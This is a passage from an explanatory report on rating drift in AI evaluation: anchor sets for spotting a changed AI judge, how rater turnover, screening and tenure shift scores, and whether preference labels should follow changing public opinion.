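Newer versions may also have information about how people received an old item. Guo gave Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 papers that ICLR had already decided on in 2026. It recognised 28, and was right all 27 times it named a first author. This information could bring other people's opinions into a score even if the prompt never mentions them, but Guo found no sign that it did. Opus 5.5 accepted 5 of the 14 papers that it recognised while reviewing, as its verdicts on similar papers would predict. Opus 4.6, however, accepted all 11 decided papers that it claimed to recognise, about twice as many as expected, although separate memory tests found no sign that it had any memory of them.

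### How an anchor set detects a changed judge

A company that uses an AI judge to monitor its chatbot will sometimes see the average score fall. The chatbot may have become worse, or the judge may have become stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two with an anchor set, a collection of frozen items that people have already scored. Unlike in the frozen-rater design, the material stays constant here, so any lasting change in its scores must come from the judge. The method works as follows:

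1. Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside some outputs with human scores between 0 and 1. Li's main set-up uses 200.
2. The current judge scores all of them, and the company records the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ones.
3. After every fifth new output from the chatbot, the judge scores one randomly chosen anchor again.
4. The company compares the new gap with the recorded average and updates a running total, which sets off an alarm if it grows large enough.
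5. A separate set of running totals tracks the scores of the chatbot's new outputs and has its own alarm.
6. If only the chatbot's alarm goes off, the company concludes that the chatbot has become worse. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of outputs after the chatbot's alarm, the company concludes that the judge has changed.

For the fourth step, let $y$ be the judge's score for an anchor and $h$ the human score. The gap on a scale from 0 to 1 is

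$$g = \frac{y-h+1}{2}$$

If the judge gives 0.70 and people gave 0.60, $g$ is 0.55. Let $g_0$ be the average gap at the start. The total that checks for a more lenient judge begins at $W_0 = 1$, and each new anchor score multiplies it:

$$W_n = W_{n-1}\big[1+\lambda_n(g_n-g_0)\big]$$

The number $\lambda_n$ sets how much weight the new gap gets and can depend only on earlier gaps. A second total, with the sign reversed, checks for a harsher judge. If the judge hasn't changed, the factor in brackets averages 1 and the total has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100, by a theorem of Jean Ville. Five qualities with two directions each give ten totals, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

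Suppose, to invent an example, that the judge becomes more lenient by 0.08 points. The average $g$ rises by half of that, say from 0.55 to 0.59. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the total grows by about 4% per anchor and reaches 100 after 118 anchors, or roughly 590 new outputs. Random variation between anchors would slow this somewhat.

Li tested the method in simulated runs with real scores. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash raised average scores by up to 0.07. The anchor alarm detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With only 50 anchors and one re-scored after every 20 outputs, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs for each kind of text.

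In another test, Li gave the same judge a stricter prompt, which also made the chatbot appear to get worse. When the last step used a window of 300 outputs, the method correctly attributed the apparent decline to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on answers and in all 120 on summaries. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs on answers in which nothing had changed.

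### When the human labels grow old

The anchor method treats the original human scores as a standard that stays correct. Li acknowledges that if people's standards change, the alarm still shows that the judge disagrees with the old labels but no longer shows that the judge has gone wrong. Here is an invented case, with an answer that favours the sugar tax:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Score from that year's raters | 0.50 | 0.60 |
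| Score from that year's version of the judge | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Judge's distance above the 2024 human score | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Judge's distance above that year's human score | 0.05 | 0.03 |

If other anchors changed in the same way, the alarm would go off even though the new judge matches current raters more closely than the old one did. An unchanged judge would not set off the alarm, even though its score of 0.55 would now be 0.05 below the current raters' score.

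Li recommends having people rescore the anchors periodically but doesn't say how often. A company that does this should keep the old labels too, because it needs both sets to see whether the human and judge scores moved together. In the table they did, with the human score rising by 0.10 and the judge's by 0.08.

Li's method combines anchors on all topics, so a judge that shifts toward one side of an issue may not set off the alarm, even after relabelling. Drift toward prevailing opinion would raise scores on one side and lower them on the other. Suppose half the anchors favour the sugar tax and half oppose it. If a new version scores the first half 0.08 higher and the second half 0.08 lower, the average gap stays the same.

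The company could keep separate totals for the two sides, but detecting a shift would take longer. There would be 20 totals instead of ten, so each would have to reach 200 to keep the same limit on false alarms, and each side would get only half of the anchor scores. In the example with a shift of 0.08, detection would take about 1,360 new outputs instead of 590.

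## How the selection, tenure and rotation of raters change the scores

A company that asks people to rescore its anchor answers every year will rarely get the same people each time. Some raters leave, some fail a quality check, and those who stay gain experience. Any of these changes can affect an answer's score, even if the answer is the same and nobody has changed their mind about its subject.

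### Changed minds and changed members

In an invented example, a pool of 100 raters scores a frozen answer in favour of a sugar tax from 0 to 100. In 2025 they give it 50 on average. A year later, 60 of them are still rating and have moved from 50 to 53. The other 40, who also averaged 50, have left, and their 40 replacements average 60. The pool's average is now $0.6\times53+0.4\times60=55.8$, and the rise of 5.8 points has two parts:

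$$\underbrace{0.6\times(53-50)}_{\text{changed minds: }1.8}+\underbrace{0.4\times(60-50)}_{\text{turnover: }4.0}=5.8$$

Less than a third of the rise comes from people who changed their minds. But the pool would still have risen by more than 1.8 points without turnover. If the 40 who left would also have moved by 3 points, the average would have reached 53, so turnover added 2.8 points to the rise. In general, if $s$ is the share of raters who stay, turnover adds

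$$(1-s)\times(\text{newcomers' average}-\text{current average of those who stayed}) = 0.4\times(60-53)=2.8$$

Suppose national support for the tax rose by 12 points that year. The pass-through is 0.48 for the whole pool (5.8/12) and 0.25 for the raters who stayed (3/12). A developer training a model on the pool's labels needs the whole-pool figure, but the figure for raters who stayed is the relevant one for a psychologist studying whether individual raters follow the public.

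Newcomers and continuing raters can also shift together. On Arena, individual voters became stricter over time, and later newcomers were stricter than earlier ones.

### How quickly a rotating pool follows the public

Rotation enlarges drift when newcomers bring current opinion with them and serving raters change their views slowly. Say the public's average score for the answer rises by 4 points a year, while serving raters move by only 1. Newcomers arrive with the public's current average, and the raters who leave are a random selection. If the programme replaces a share $\rho$ of the pool each year, the pool's distance $G$ behind the public follows

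$$G_{\text{next year}}=(1-\rho)\,(G_{\text{this year}}+3)$$

Starting level with the public, the pool would move like this:

| Share replaced each year | Pool's rise in the first year | Pool's rise over five years | Distance behind the public after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 8.9 | 11.1 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 13.1 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 17.1 | 2.9 |

With any steady rotation, the distance between the pool and the public eventually stops growing, and the pool rises by 4 points a year, as fast as the public. Faster rotation shortens the lag. In a one-year study, a pool that replaces a quarter of its members would show a pass-through of 0.44, although its pass-through would eventually reach 1 if the public kept moving at that rate.

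The calculation assumes that newcomers hold the same views as the public, which depends on how the programme recruits and screens them.

### Who ends up in the pool

Paid raters may differ politically from the public. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021) paid American crowd workers \$1.50 to judge eight statements, six of them about COVID-19, on a six-step scale from "pants-on-fire" to "true". The researchers describe the sample as well balanced, but of the 100 people who completed the task in May 2020, 50% called themselves liberal or very liberal, 26% moderate, and 24% conservative or very conservative. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 52% to 24%.

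Those 100 people were also a minority of the 334 who started. Of the rest, 188 quit, most before judging a single statement, and 46 failed quality checks, such as whether they rated an obviously true statement above an obviously false one. The figures on workers' politics cover only those who finished, so they don't show whether dropping out changed the political balance.

A change in the raters' political balance could look like a change in opinion. If 70% of liberals, 50% of moderates and 30% of conservatives preferred the answer in favour of the sugar tax, a pool with the political make-up of the COVID-19 study would prefer it 55% of the time. If the next pool had 40% liberals and 34% conservatives, that would fall to 51%, even though no group had changed its view. This 4-point fall is as large as the whole adjusted shift in the earlier sugar-tax example.

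A developer who records raters' politics can calculate the average score for each political group and combine the averages in fixed proportions. This removes the effect of a changing political mix, but it can't make liberal crowd workers representative of liberals in general.

In the COVID-19 study, workers' politics were only weakly associated with their accuracy. Very conservative workers, who made up only 9% of the sample, chose the same category as the professional fact-checkers 13% of the time, compared with 16% to 21% for the other groups. They also scored slightly lower on a measure that gives credit for near misses.

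### Removing people who disagree

Many programmes test raters before or during the work and drop those who often disagree with the others. This can catch careless raters, but on a contested question it also removes those who hold the minority view.

Take 100 applicants, of whom 60 prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B. If the programme drops 20 of the 40 dissenters, 60 of the remaining 80 raters prefer A, and a 60% majority has become 75%. Now suppose opinion changes over a few years until only 40% of applicants prefer A. The effect of dropping half the dissenters then depends on how the programme decides who is a dissenter:

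| Share of applicants who prefer A | Share of the pool who prefer A if dissent means disagreeing with the current majority | Share of the pool who prefer A if dissent means disagreeing with an old answer key that favours A |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 75% |
| 40% | 25% | 57% |

Screening raters against the current majority turns a 20-point change in applicants' opinion into a 50-point change in the rater pool, 2.5 times as large. If the programme keeps the old answer key when 60 of 100 applicants have come to prefer B, it drops 30 of those 60. The remaining pool has 40 people who prefer A and 30 who prefer B, so it still has a majority for A even though most applicants prefer B.

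Both effects would usually be smaller in practice, because programmes judge agreement over many items, and a rater who dislikes the sugar tax may agree with the other raters on the rest. The effects would be largest in a programme that rates mostly political answers. Like pay for agreement, this kind of screening can increase the majority's share of the labels without changing anyone's opinion. Screening does this by removing raters, while pay for agreement gives them a reason to misreport their views.

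### Screening for consistency

A programme might instead drop raters who contradict themselves. That seems more neutral, since supporters and opponents of a tax can both be consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that it can still change the verdict. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. They grouped the requests by theme and calculated, for each rater and theme,

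$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of the rater's scores picked at random}}$$

The more consistent half of the raters, those below the median ratio, scored requests as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the pool's average by about 6.6 points. The abstract mistakenly presents the full 13.2-point gap as the effect of filtering.

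The abstract also states that filtering flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. In the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random, with a score of 50 as the threshold for calling a request harmful. Compared with draws from the whole pool, the majority verdict flipped on 17 requests when all five raters came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. Those 28 flips would be 18.6% of about 150 requests. If the researchers calculated the percentage that way, filtering out inconsistent raters accounts for only the 17 flips, or about 11% of verdicts.

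The ratio may also penalise careful raters. No one in PluriHarms scored the same request twice, so the ratio measures how much a person's scores vary among different requests on one theme. A rater who scores every request about drugs between 80 and 90 looks consistent. Someone who scores a question about safe storage at 10 and a recipe for a dangerous drug at 90 can look inconsistent, although the requests differ. This could partly explain why raters with low ratios gave higher harm scores.

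A check of the pool's demographics might not reveal the shift, because age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures explained little of the difference in the raters' ratios. A programme could therefore screen its raters and get noticeably stricter labels from a pool with nearly the same political and demographic make-up as before. If it introduced the screening between two years, its chart would show rising concern about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether the screened labels would train a better reward model.

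### What exam markers show about tenure

A rater who stays in a pool may become harsher, faster or more skilled. Exam researchers call such changes differential rater functioning over time, and have studied them because a student's mark shouldn't depend on when a marker reads the essay.

In *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001) distinguish three kinds of change in a rater's scoring: changes in severity, changes in how the rater uses the scale, such as a growing preference for middle marks, and changes due to practice or fatigue. They simulated raters with known changes to test whether a statistical model would detect them. The model worked well for moderate or larger changes in severity and use of the scale, but it had a better than 50% chance of detecting practice or fatigue only when the effect was very large. A scoring programme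 could therefore find no sign of fatigue even if its raters were tired.

Real markers' scoring also changes over time. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) studied how markers scored the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American high-school students take. Some markers' accuracy changed significantly as scoring progressed, and others began to use the scale differently.

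These changes can have little combined effect on scores. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) describes three rounds of a test used in several American states from 2016 to 2018. The company's researchers compared markers' scores with experts' scores on a set of benchmark answers. Mathematics marking was fairly stable, while marking of short English answers became slightly harsher. Essay markers became slightly harsher on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on a student's score was less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points.

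That is reassuring for exams, although it comes from a company that sells scoring. It's less reassuring for chatbot ratings, where the score for a political answer may depend on a single comparison. A student's total combines many marks, so harsh and lenient ones can offset each other. Exam markers also work from detailed criteria and benchmark answers, which leave less room for personal views. These exam studies measure severity, accuracy and use of the scale, so they would detect a marker who came to agree with a student's politics only if the marks changed enough to affect one of those measures.

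### The same texts, before and after

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. The labels named 20 techniques, such as flattery. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in a week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the first 30 again.

The total number of technique labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average only 65% of a technique's original labels remained in the second round. Agreement between raters rose from 0.319 to 0.327 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, but the rise was not statistically significant. A programme that tracked only totals and agreement would have missed the changes in individual labels.

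Part of that movement probably came from learning. The raters worked faster, felt more competent and often replaced a vague label with a more specific one. The researchers also gave a language model 30 labelled examples and measured how well it labelled the dialogues from the middle of the project. It scored 0.536 with examples from the last round and 0.521 with examples from the first, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

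Markiewicz and colleagues take the gain as a sign of better data. But the same 25 people also labeled the test dialogues, after the researchers clarified the task in a session. By the last round they may have settled into habits they had formed midway, which would raise the model's score without making any label more correct. The results concern consistency and competence, and a few weeks is a short time for public attitudes to change.

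Chance may also explain some of the changed labels. In another dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one rater gave the same response, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", a 10, a 50 and a 100 on different occasions. If chance added an error with a standard deviation of 20 points to every score, the average change among the 60 continuing raters in the sugar-tax example would have a standard error of about 3.7 points, larger than the 3-point shift. If each rater scored 20 answers on the same subject instead of one, and the errors were independent, the standard error would fall to 0.8 points.

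### Returning workers and new ones

Roitero and colleagues continued the COVID-19 study in June, July and August, using the same 60 statements. Each month, they recruited 100 new workers and invited earlier ones back.

Among new workers, agreement with the fact-checkers fell in the later months, and the August judgements had the lowest correlation with those of earlier months. This seems to reflect a drop in new workers' effort more than a drift in people's beliefs about the pandemic. The researchers read the workers' explanations for the 24 statements that people most persistently misjudged. Careless answers, such as a link to an unrelated page with no explanation, rose from 27 in May to 166 in August. The average time per statement fell from 222 seconds to 140.

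Returning workers did at least as well as new ones in nearly every comparison, and their average error stayed about the same from month to month. In August they spent 213 seconds per statement, compared with 140 for new workers. With only new workers, the programme would have recorded a decline that was much weaker among returning workers.

The researchers conclude that workers learn from experience, but their comparison can't show this by itself because people who accept a second invitation may have been more careful from the start. Comparing their first attempts with those of workers who never returned would help distinguish these explanations. Returning workers also generally received different statements, so their scores don't show whether they changed their minds about any particular claim.

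Opinion affected some answers. On 13 of the 24 statements, workers relied on how plausible a claim sounded or on only part of it, and in most of these cases they had already found a fact-check with the correct verdict. The study compares workers only with fact-checkers, so it can't show whether their errors moved with public opinion. Researchers could test this by comparing the direction of the errors with polls on the same claims from May to August 2020.

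### When raters serve together

Raters who discuss their work may come to share an interpretation. For *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues hired two groups of four people for ten weeks to label online comments for qualities such as curiosity, compassion and moral outrage. The groups trained together, helped refine the definitions and met weekly to discuss difficult examples. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.52 across five qualities, compared with 0.27 for an earlier crowd whose members worked alone.

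The meetings may not have caused the whole difference. The researchers also interviewed the raters before hiring them, gave them more training and used a different selection of comments. The raters may also have been unusually alike, since none who answered a survey placed themselves at the political centre or to its right. One wrote that it was very difficult to remain unbiased about far-right politics. The study measures agreement within the groups and contains no outside measure of opinion.

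Rotation can reduce drift if discussion pulls raters toward a view of their own. Suppose public opinion on the sugar tax stays the same all year, but 100 raters who meet weekly persuade one another, and their average score for the frozen answer rises from 50 to 56. If the programme then replaces 40 of them with newcomers who average 50, the formula for the effect of turnover gives $0.4\times(50-56)=-2.4$. The pool's average falls to 53.6, which is 3.6 points above where it started instead of 6.

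Whether rotation enlarges or reduces a shift in scores depends on whether new raters lean further in that direction than the raters who stayed, and on how the new raters are trained. New raters who join the weekly meetings may quickly adopt the group's view, and replacing people would then change the scores much less than the new raters' private opinions suggest.

### One new reviewer

One new rater can hide an improvement in the product being scored. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) analysed 2,611 recordings of job interviews that an AI agent conducted for a recruitment firm between March and August 2026. Reviewers scored them for faults such as delays, frozen video and poor conversation structure. Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch and worked alone until late May, when reviewer B took over about half of each batch. A third reviewer scored 47 recordings in a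 single batch.

Reviewer B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A's on recordings from the same batches. Differences between reviewers explained far more of the variation in scores than when the interviews took place. An interview's batch explained 1.4% of the variation, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%.

To see how this distorts a trend, compare an earlier batch (1) with a later one (2), both scored only by A and B. Let $M$ be a batch's average score, $Q$ the agent's real quality at the time, $b$ the share of the batch that B scored, and $d$ B's average score minus A's on the same work (here −0.79). Apart from random error,

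$$M_2-M_1=(Q_2-Q_1)+(b_2-b_1)\,d$$

B's share of the work rose from zero in early May to 43% in the batch of 10 August, which lowered the average score by $0.43\times0.79\approx0.34$. Over the same period, the agent's adjusted quality rose by 0.48, so the raw average rose by only 0.13 (the small discrepancy is rounding). Over the whole study, the raw scores had almost no trend, while the adjusted scores rose by 0.10 standard deviations a month.

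A single correction for severity would not have worked. B was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than A on delays, where a reviewer has to decide how long is too long, but the two agreed on frozen video, which either happens or doesn't. B was also stricter than A on most of the scale but more lenient on the worst faults, reporting critical failures less often. Similarly, a rater of chatbot answers could be harsh about tone, lenient about factual errors and harsher toward one political side, and a programme would need a separate estimate for each.

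### How overlap separates raters from what they score

Zhang and Esposito recommend that a programme have at least one rater who scores in every batch, and give part of each batch to two raters. It should estimate the differences between raters within batches before it calculates any trend. It should also assign the work at random, because a rater who gets the harder cases will look harsh.

Overlap also works when no one stays for the whole period. If Ana scores the January and February batches and Ben scores February and March, the programme can use their February scores to estimate how much harsher Ben is, then adjust his March scores to Ana's scale. If Ana leaves after February and Ben starts in March, a fall in the scores could come from Ben's severity or from worse answers. Linking scores across more handovers is less precise, because each handover adds error. If the standard error of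 each estimated difference between raters is 0.1 and the errors are independent, the standard error after four handovers is 0.2.

The method assumes that each rater's severity stays constant. In the interview study, the gap between B and A ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across the nine batches they shared, which is more variation than chance would explain. The gap showed no trend, so constant severity is a reasonable approximation for changes over several months.

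Overlap between raters can't detect a change that all of them share. If A and B had both become more lenient at the same rate, the gap between them would have stayed the same and the agent would have seemed to improve. The researchers therefore looked for evidence outside the ratings. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which is evidence that the agent improved but doesn't measure by how much.

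Drift toward prevailing opinion could well be a shared change of this kind. If the material being scored also changes, the adjustment would wrongly attribute the drift to the answers. On frozen items, any movement that remains after the adjustment comes from the raters. In the example with 100 raters, adjusting for rater identity would keep the 3-point movement among those who stayed and count the newcomers' extra 7 points as leniency. That is useful for studying how individual raters change their minds, but if the newcomers scored the answer higher because they held more current views, the adjustment would remove much of the pool's response to public opinion.

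### Estimating severity period by period

The interview study treats a score as a sum of quality, severity and error. Psychometricians often prefer the many-facet Rasch model, which handles scales whose steps may be unequally difficult. (The equation for people and language models that rate summaries was an example.) To allow severity to change, they give each rater $j$ a separate severity $H_{jt}$ for each period $t$. With one quality per answer,

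$$\ln\frac{\Pr(k+1\text{ points})}{\Pr(k\text{ points})}=Q_s-H_{jt}-T_k$$

As before, $Q_s$ is the quality of answer $s$ and $T_k$ is the difficulty of that step on the scale. A program searches for the values that best fit all the scores together. Adding 1 to every quality and every severity would not change the predictions, so the analyst must fix a reference point, for instance by setting the average severity in the first period to 0. Frozen items, whose $Q_s$ must stay the same in every period, then make severity comparable across periods.

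For example, a rater with a severity of 0 in January gives a frozen answer with a quality of 1 the higher of two neighbouring scores 73% of the time, if the step between them has a difficulty of 0. If this falls to 62% in June, the log-odds have dropped from 1.0 to 0.5, so the rater's severity has risen by 0.5. The standard error of that change is about 0.7 with 20 such scores in each period, which is too large to distinguish the change from chance, and about 0.2 with 200.

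When raters score few items, some models reduce the noise by assuming that a rater's severity starts from its value in the previous period:

$$H_{jt}\sim N(H_{j,t-1},\,\sigma_j)$$

This is a normal distribution centred on the earlier value. Its standard deviation $\sigma_j$ is small for a steady rater and large for one whose standards fluctuate. The analyst has to state beforehand how large such changes are likely to be. If the data are sparse and the analyst expects almost no change, the model will smooth away real drift.

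To measure which side raters favour on the sugar tax, researchers could add a term for lean:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(k+1\text{ points})}{\Pr(k\text{ points})}=Q_s-H_{jt}+v_sL_{jt}-T_k$$

Here $v_s$ is 1 for an answer that supports the tax and −1 for one that opposes it, and $L_{jt}$ is the rater's lean toward the tax in that period. Suppose that between 2025 and 2026 the log-odds of a higher score rise by 0.3 for frozen answers in favour and fall by 0.1 for frozen answers against. Then severity has fallen by 0.1 and lean has risen by 0.2. Only the change in lean could be drift toward prevailing opinion, and researchers would still have to compare it with polls.

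### Varying rotation on purpose

None of these studies compares changes in scores with changes in public opinion. An experiment could make that comparison by recruiting raters through one channel and assigning them at random to two pools. One pool would keep its members for a year, and the other would replace a quarter of them every three months. Both would score the same pairs of answers throughout the year, on issues that are polled regularly, including some on which opinion was stable.

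If newcomers bring current opinion with them, the rotating pool's scores should follow the polls more closely than the permanent pool's. The permanent pool's scores should also shift on issues where public opinion stayed the same if raters persuade one another. The programme could train half of the newcomers alongside existing raters and the other half separately, to see whether newcomers pick up the group's view during training.

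Recruitment would have to stay the same throughout the year. A new advertisement that attracted more conservatives could change the rotating pool's scores but not the permanent pool's, and the difference would look like an effect of rotation. The researchers should therefore ask all newcomers for their views on each issue before their first rating, and compare the answers with that month's polls.

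## Whether scores should follow when opinion changes

Even a developer who could measure exactly how much scores shift when opinion changes would have to decide how much they should shift. Raters who score an answer differently this year may have thought harder about the question, or they may have been tired. On some subjects but not others, a considered change of mind may be a good reason to retrain a model.

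### The same patients, a few days apart

*Moral Change or Noise?* measures how steady people's moral judgements are. In each of five sessions, about two days apart, online participants read 60 pairs of imaginary kidney patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The patients differed on eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

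On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when one patient had the advantage on seven of the eight features. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will contradict themselves on about a third of retests, so a single reversal a year later is weak evidence that they changed their mind.

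The researchers also trained models to predict the participants' choices. They compared 147 people whose repeated answers and apparent criteria were both steady with 153 people for whom both were unsteady. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group when each person had their own model, and 5 points higher when one model learned from everybody. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because even a model that has perfectly learned someone's usual answers will be wrong when the person departs from them. But a constant rate of departures can't explain why the unsteady group's errors grew with the number of comparisons since training in three of four tests. Either these people's criteria were changing or their answers were getting noisier.

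The researchers consider a change legitimate if it comes from reflection, experience or new values, and arbitrary if it comes from causes such as fatigue or inattention. Participants with steady answers relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been saving effort, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier choices, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later choices are better. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right and that developers need to ask people for their reasons. Reasons are imperfect evidence too, since at the end of the study the steadiest participants tended to name more features as important than their choices reflected.

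*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes decisions in three stages: people evaluate the options on separate grounds, weigh those grounds against each other, and then decide. This suggests asking which stage changed when a rater's choice changes. If a rater still judges that patient A would gain more years and that patient B has waited longer, but now chooses B, the weighing has changed. If the rater no longer mentions waiting time, inattention is more likely. The paper also notes that some values have no common scale, so a person may have no settled preference between two options. A forced choice could then go either way without the person changing their mind.

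A rating programme could also repeat items within a session to estimate noise. If 12% of verdicts reverse within an hour and 20% reverse after a year, the 8-point difference is a better guide to real change than the full 20%. Noise can also shift an average. If 70% of careful raters prefer an answer and a fifth of the pool starts clicking at random, the answer's win rate falls from 70% to 66%, which a developer might mistake for falling support.

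### Three roles for a rater

A change of mind that passes these checks may still not justify changing the scores. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the design of a rating programme should depend on why the developer consults raters, and describes three roles raters can play.

Raters can have three roles. In the first, they extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 InstructGPT project this way, writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In the second, raters supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. In the third, they have authority because they represent the public, so their verdict gives the designers a reason to act whether or not it is correct.

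The roles lead to different conclusions when public opinion moves. The percentages here are invented:

| Answer and change in opinion | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon." Belief in the myth that it is rises from 55% to 70%. | No change, unless the designers start to believe the myth | No change, because the spread of a myth is not evidence about the Moon | The public can't make the myth true |
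| An email greets a stranger by first name. Acceptance rises from 40% to 60%. | Change only if the designers change their house style | Follow, because politeness depends on what people accept | Could follow, but a binding vote seems unnecessary |
| An essay argues for legal assisted dying. Support rises from 45% to 55%. | Change only if the designers change their minds | The rise shows what people think, not who is right | Follow, if the raters represent the public |

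Adding raters can make the majority less accurate on factual questions. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each of 101 raters independently has a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If a myth lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Coyne therefore recommends choosing raters for their knowledge when an answer depends on facts.

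If a rater marked a reply as rude for using a first name when most people thought that was rude, the label can become wrong as manners change, even though the rater made no mistake. Scores for manners should therefore follow opinion in the country concerned, moving about one point for each point that opinion moves (a pass-through near 1).

On assisted dying, the developer's only reason to follow the public is the public's authority to decide, and few rater pools have that authority. Coyne says a pool must be a random or representative sample, and the designers must agree to be bound by its decision. The crowd workers in the COVID-19 study, half of them liberal, wouldn't qualify. If such a pool changed its view, that wouldn't be a decision by the public, though the developer would learn something about the pool.

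Authority doesn't require scores to follow every poll either. A legislature keeps its mandate between elections, and a panel of raters drawn in 2025 could similarly keep its mandate until 2027. Coyne takes majority rule as a starting point for combining votes. Under that rule, the decision changes if support rises from 45% to 55%, but not if it rises from 55% to 70%.

Someone who thinks there is a correct answer about assisted dying could reject the table's last row. They would treat raters as evidence about morality too, and would give weight to a shift in opinion that followed years of experience with a law, but not to one that followed an advertising campaign. Coyne rules out treating raters as evidence where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the question. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether morality has such a standard.

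Coyne's own example of a political controversy is harder for the authority view. He asks whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer, and he leaves that choice to representatives of the public, although the question has a factual answer. If a majority came to prefer refusal, the model would have to withhold an important fact. Coyne allows that the raters' discretion can have limits, and this seems a good place to set one.

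An answer about assisted dying may describe the law, adopt a tone and take a side. Coyne recommends rating these elements separately, with different raters, instructions and ways of combining votes for each. If a developer asks only which answer is better and the score changes, the developer can't tell which part of the change to accept.

### Giving older labels less weight

Non-stationary DPO, the method that Son and colleagues propose for changing preferences, adapts DPO by giving each preference pair a weight that depends on its age. If $T$ is the present time step, $t_i$ the step at which a rater labelled pair $i$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1, the training loss is

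$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the score gap that the model's own probabilities imply between the chosen and rejected answers. The newest labels, from step $T-1$, have a weight of 1. With a discount factor of 0.95 a month, a label one year older keeps $0.95^{12}\approx54\%$ of that weight, a label two years older keeps 29%, and a label three years older keeps 16%.

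Suppose that raters preferred answer A 40% of the time in the first year of a two-year archive and 60% in the second, with the same number of labels each month. Without discounting, the average preference for A is 50%. Multiplying each label's weight by 0.95 for every month of its age raises the average to 53%, and using 0.8 instead raises it to 59%, close to current opinion. But stronger discounting also makes the estimates noisier, because older labels count for less. Even an endless archive would carry no more total weight than 20 months of new labels with a factor of 0.95, or 5 months with a factor of 0.8.

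Son and colleagues tested the method on a small Llama 2 model, using datasets with 100 artificial time steps and three kinds of simulated drift:

- In one set of tests, the labels began with American answers to questions about global issues and gradually blended into those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The method predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO.
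- In another, the labels switched from one reward model's preferences to another's. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, the advantage over methods without discounting reached as much as 20 points.
- In a third, the labels moved from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. With a gradual change, the advantage was over 10 points.

The method matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift. Simply adding the time step to each prompt didn't help much.

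In the third set of tests, the researchers calculated the discount factor from the date of the switch. Their formula gives about 0.91 for a switch at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. A developer would rarely know when opinion changed, but the exact factor may not matter much, because final accuracy in a simpler synthetic test was similar for factors between 0.5 and 0.9.

*PEARL* (2026), a later method that forgets selectively when only some preferences change, also relies on simulated drift. In one test, 75% of users changed their preferences during the first three of ten rounds and then stopped. The researchers expect preferences to settle, so they left out continuous drift as unrealistic. Only real data could show whether opinion on a contested question settles.

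In non-stationary DPO, a label's weight depends only on its date. If Son and colleagues had run the third set of tests in reverse, the same method would have moved the model away from the safety labels just as efficiently. It would also give more weight to a new label that repeats the Great Wall myth than to an old, correct one. A developer could reduce this problem by using separate discount factors, perhaps 1 for well-established facts, so that those labels never lose weight, and a lower value for manners. *Moral Change or Noise?* similarly distinguishes legitimate changes, where reweighting may be suitable, from noisy answers, which call for training methods that tolerate wrong labels.

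### The case for following opinion

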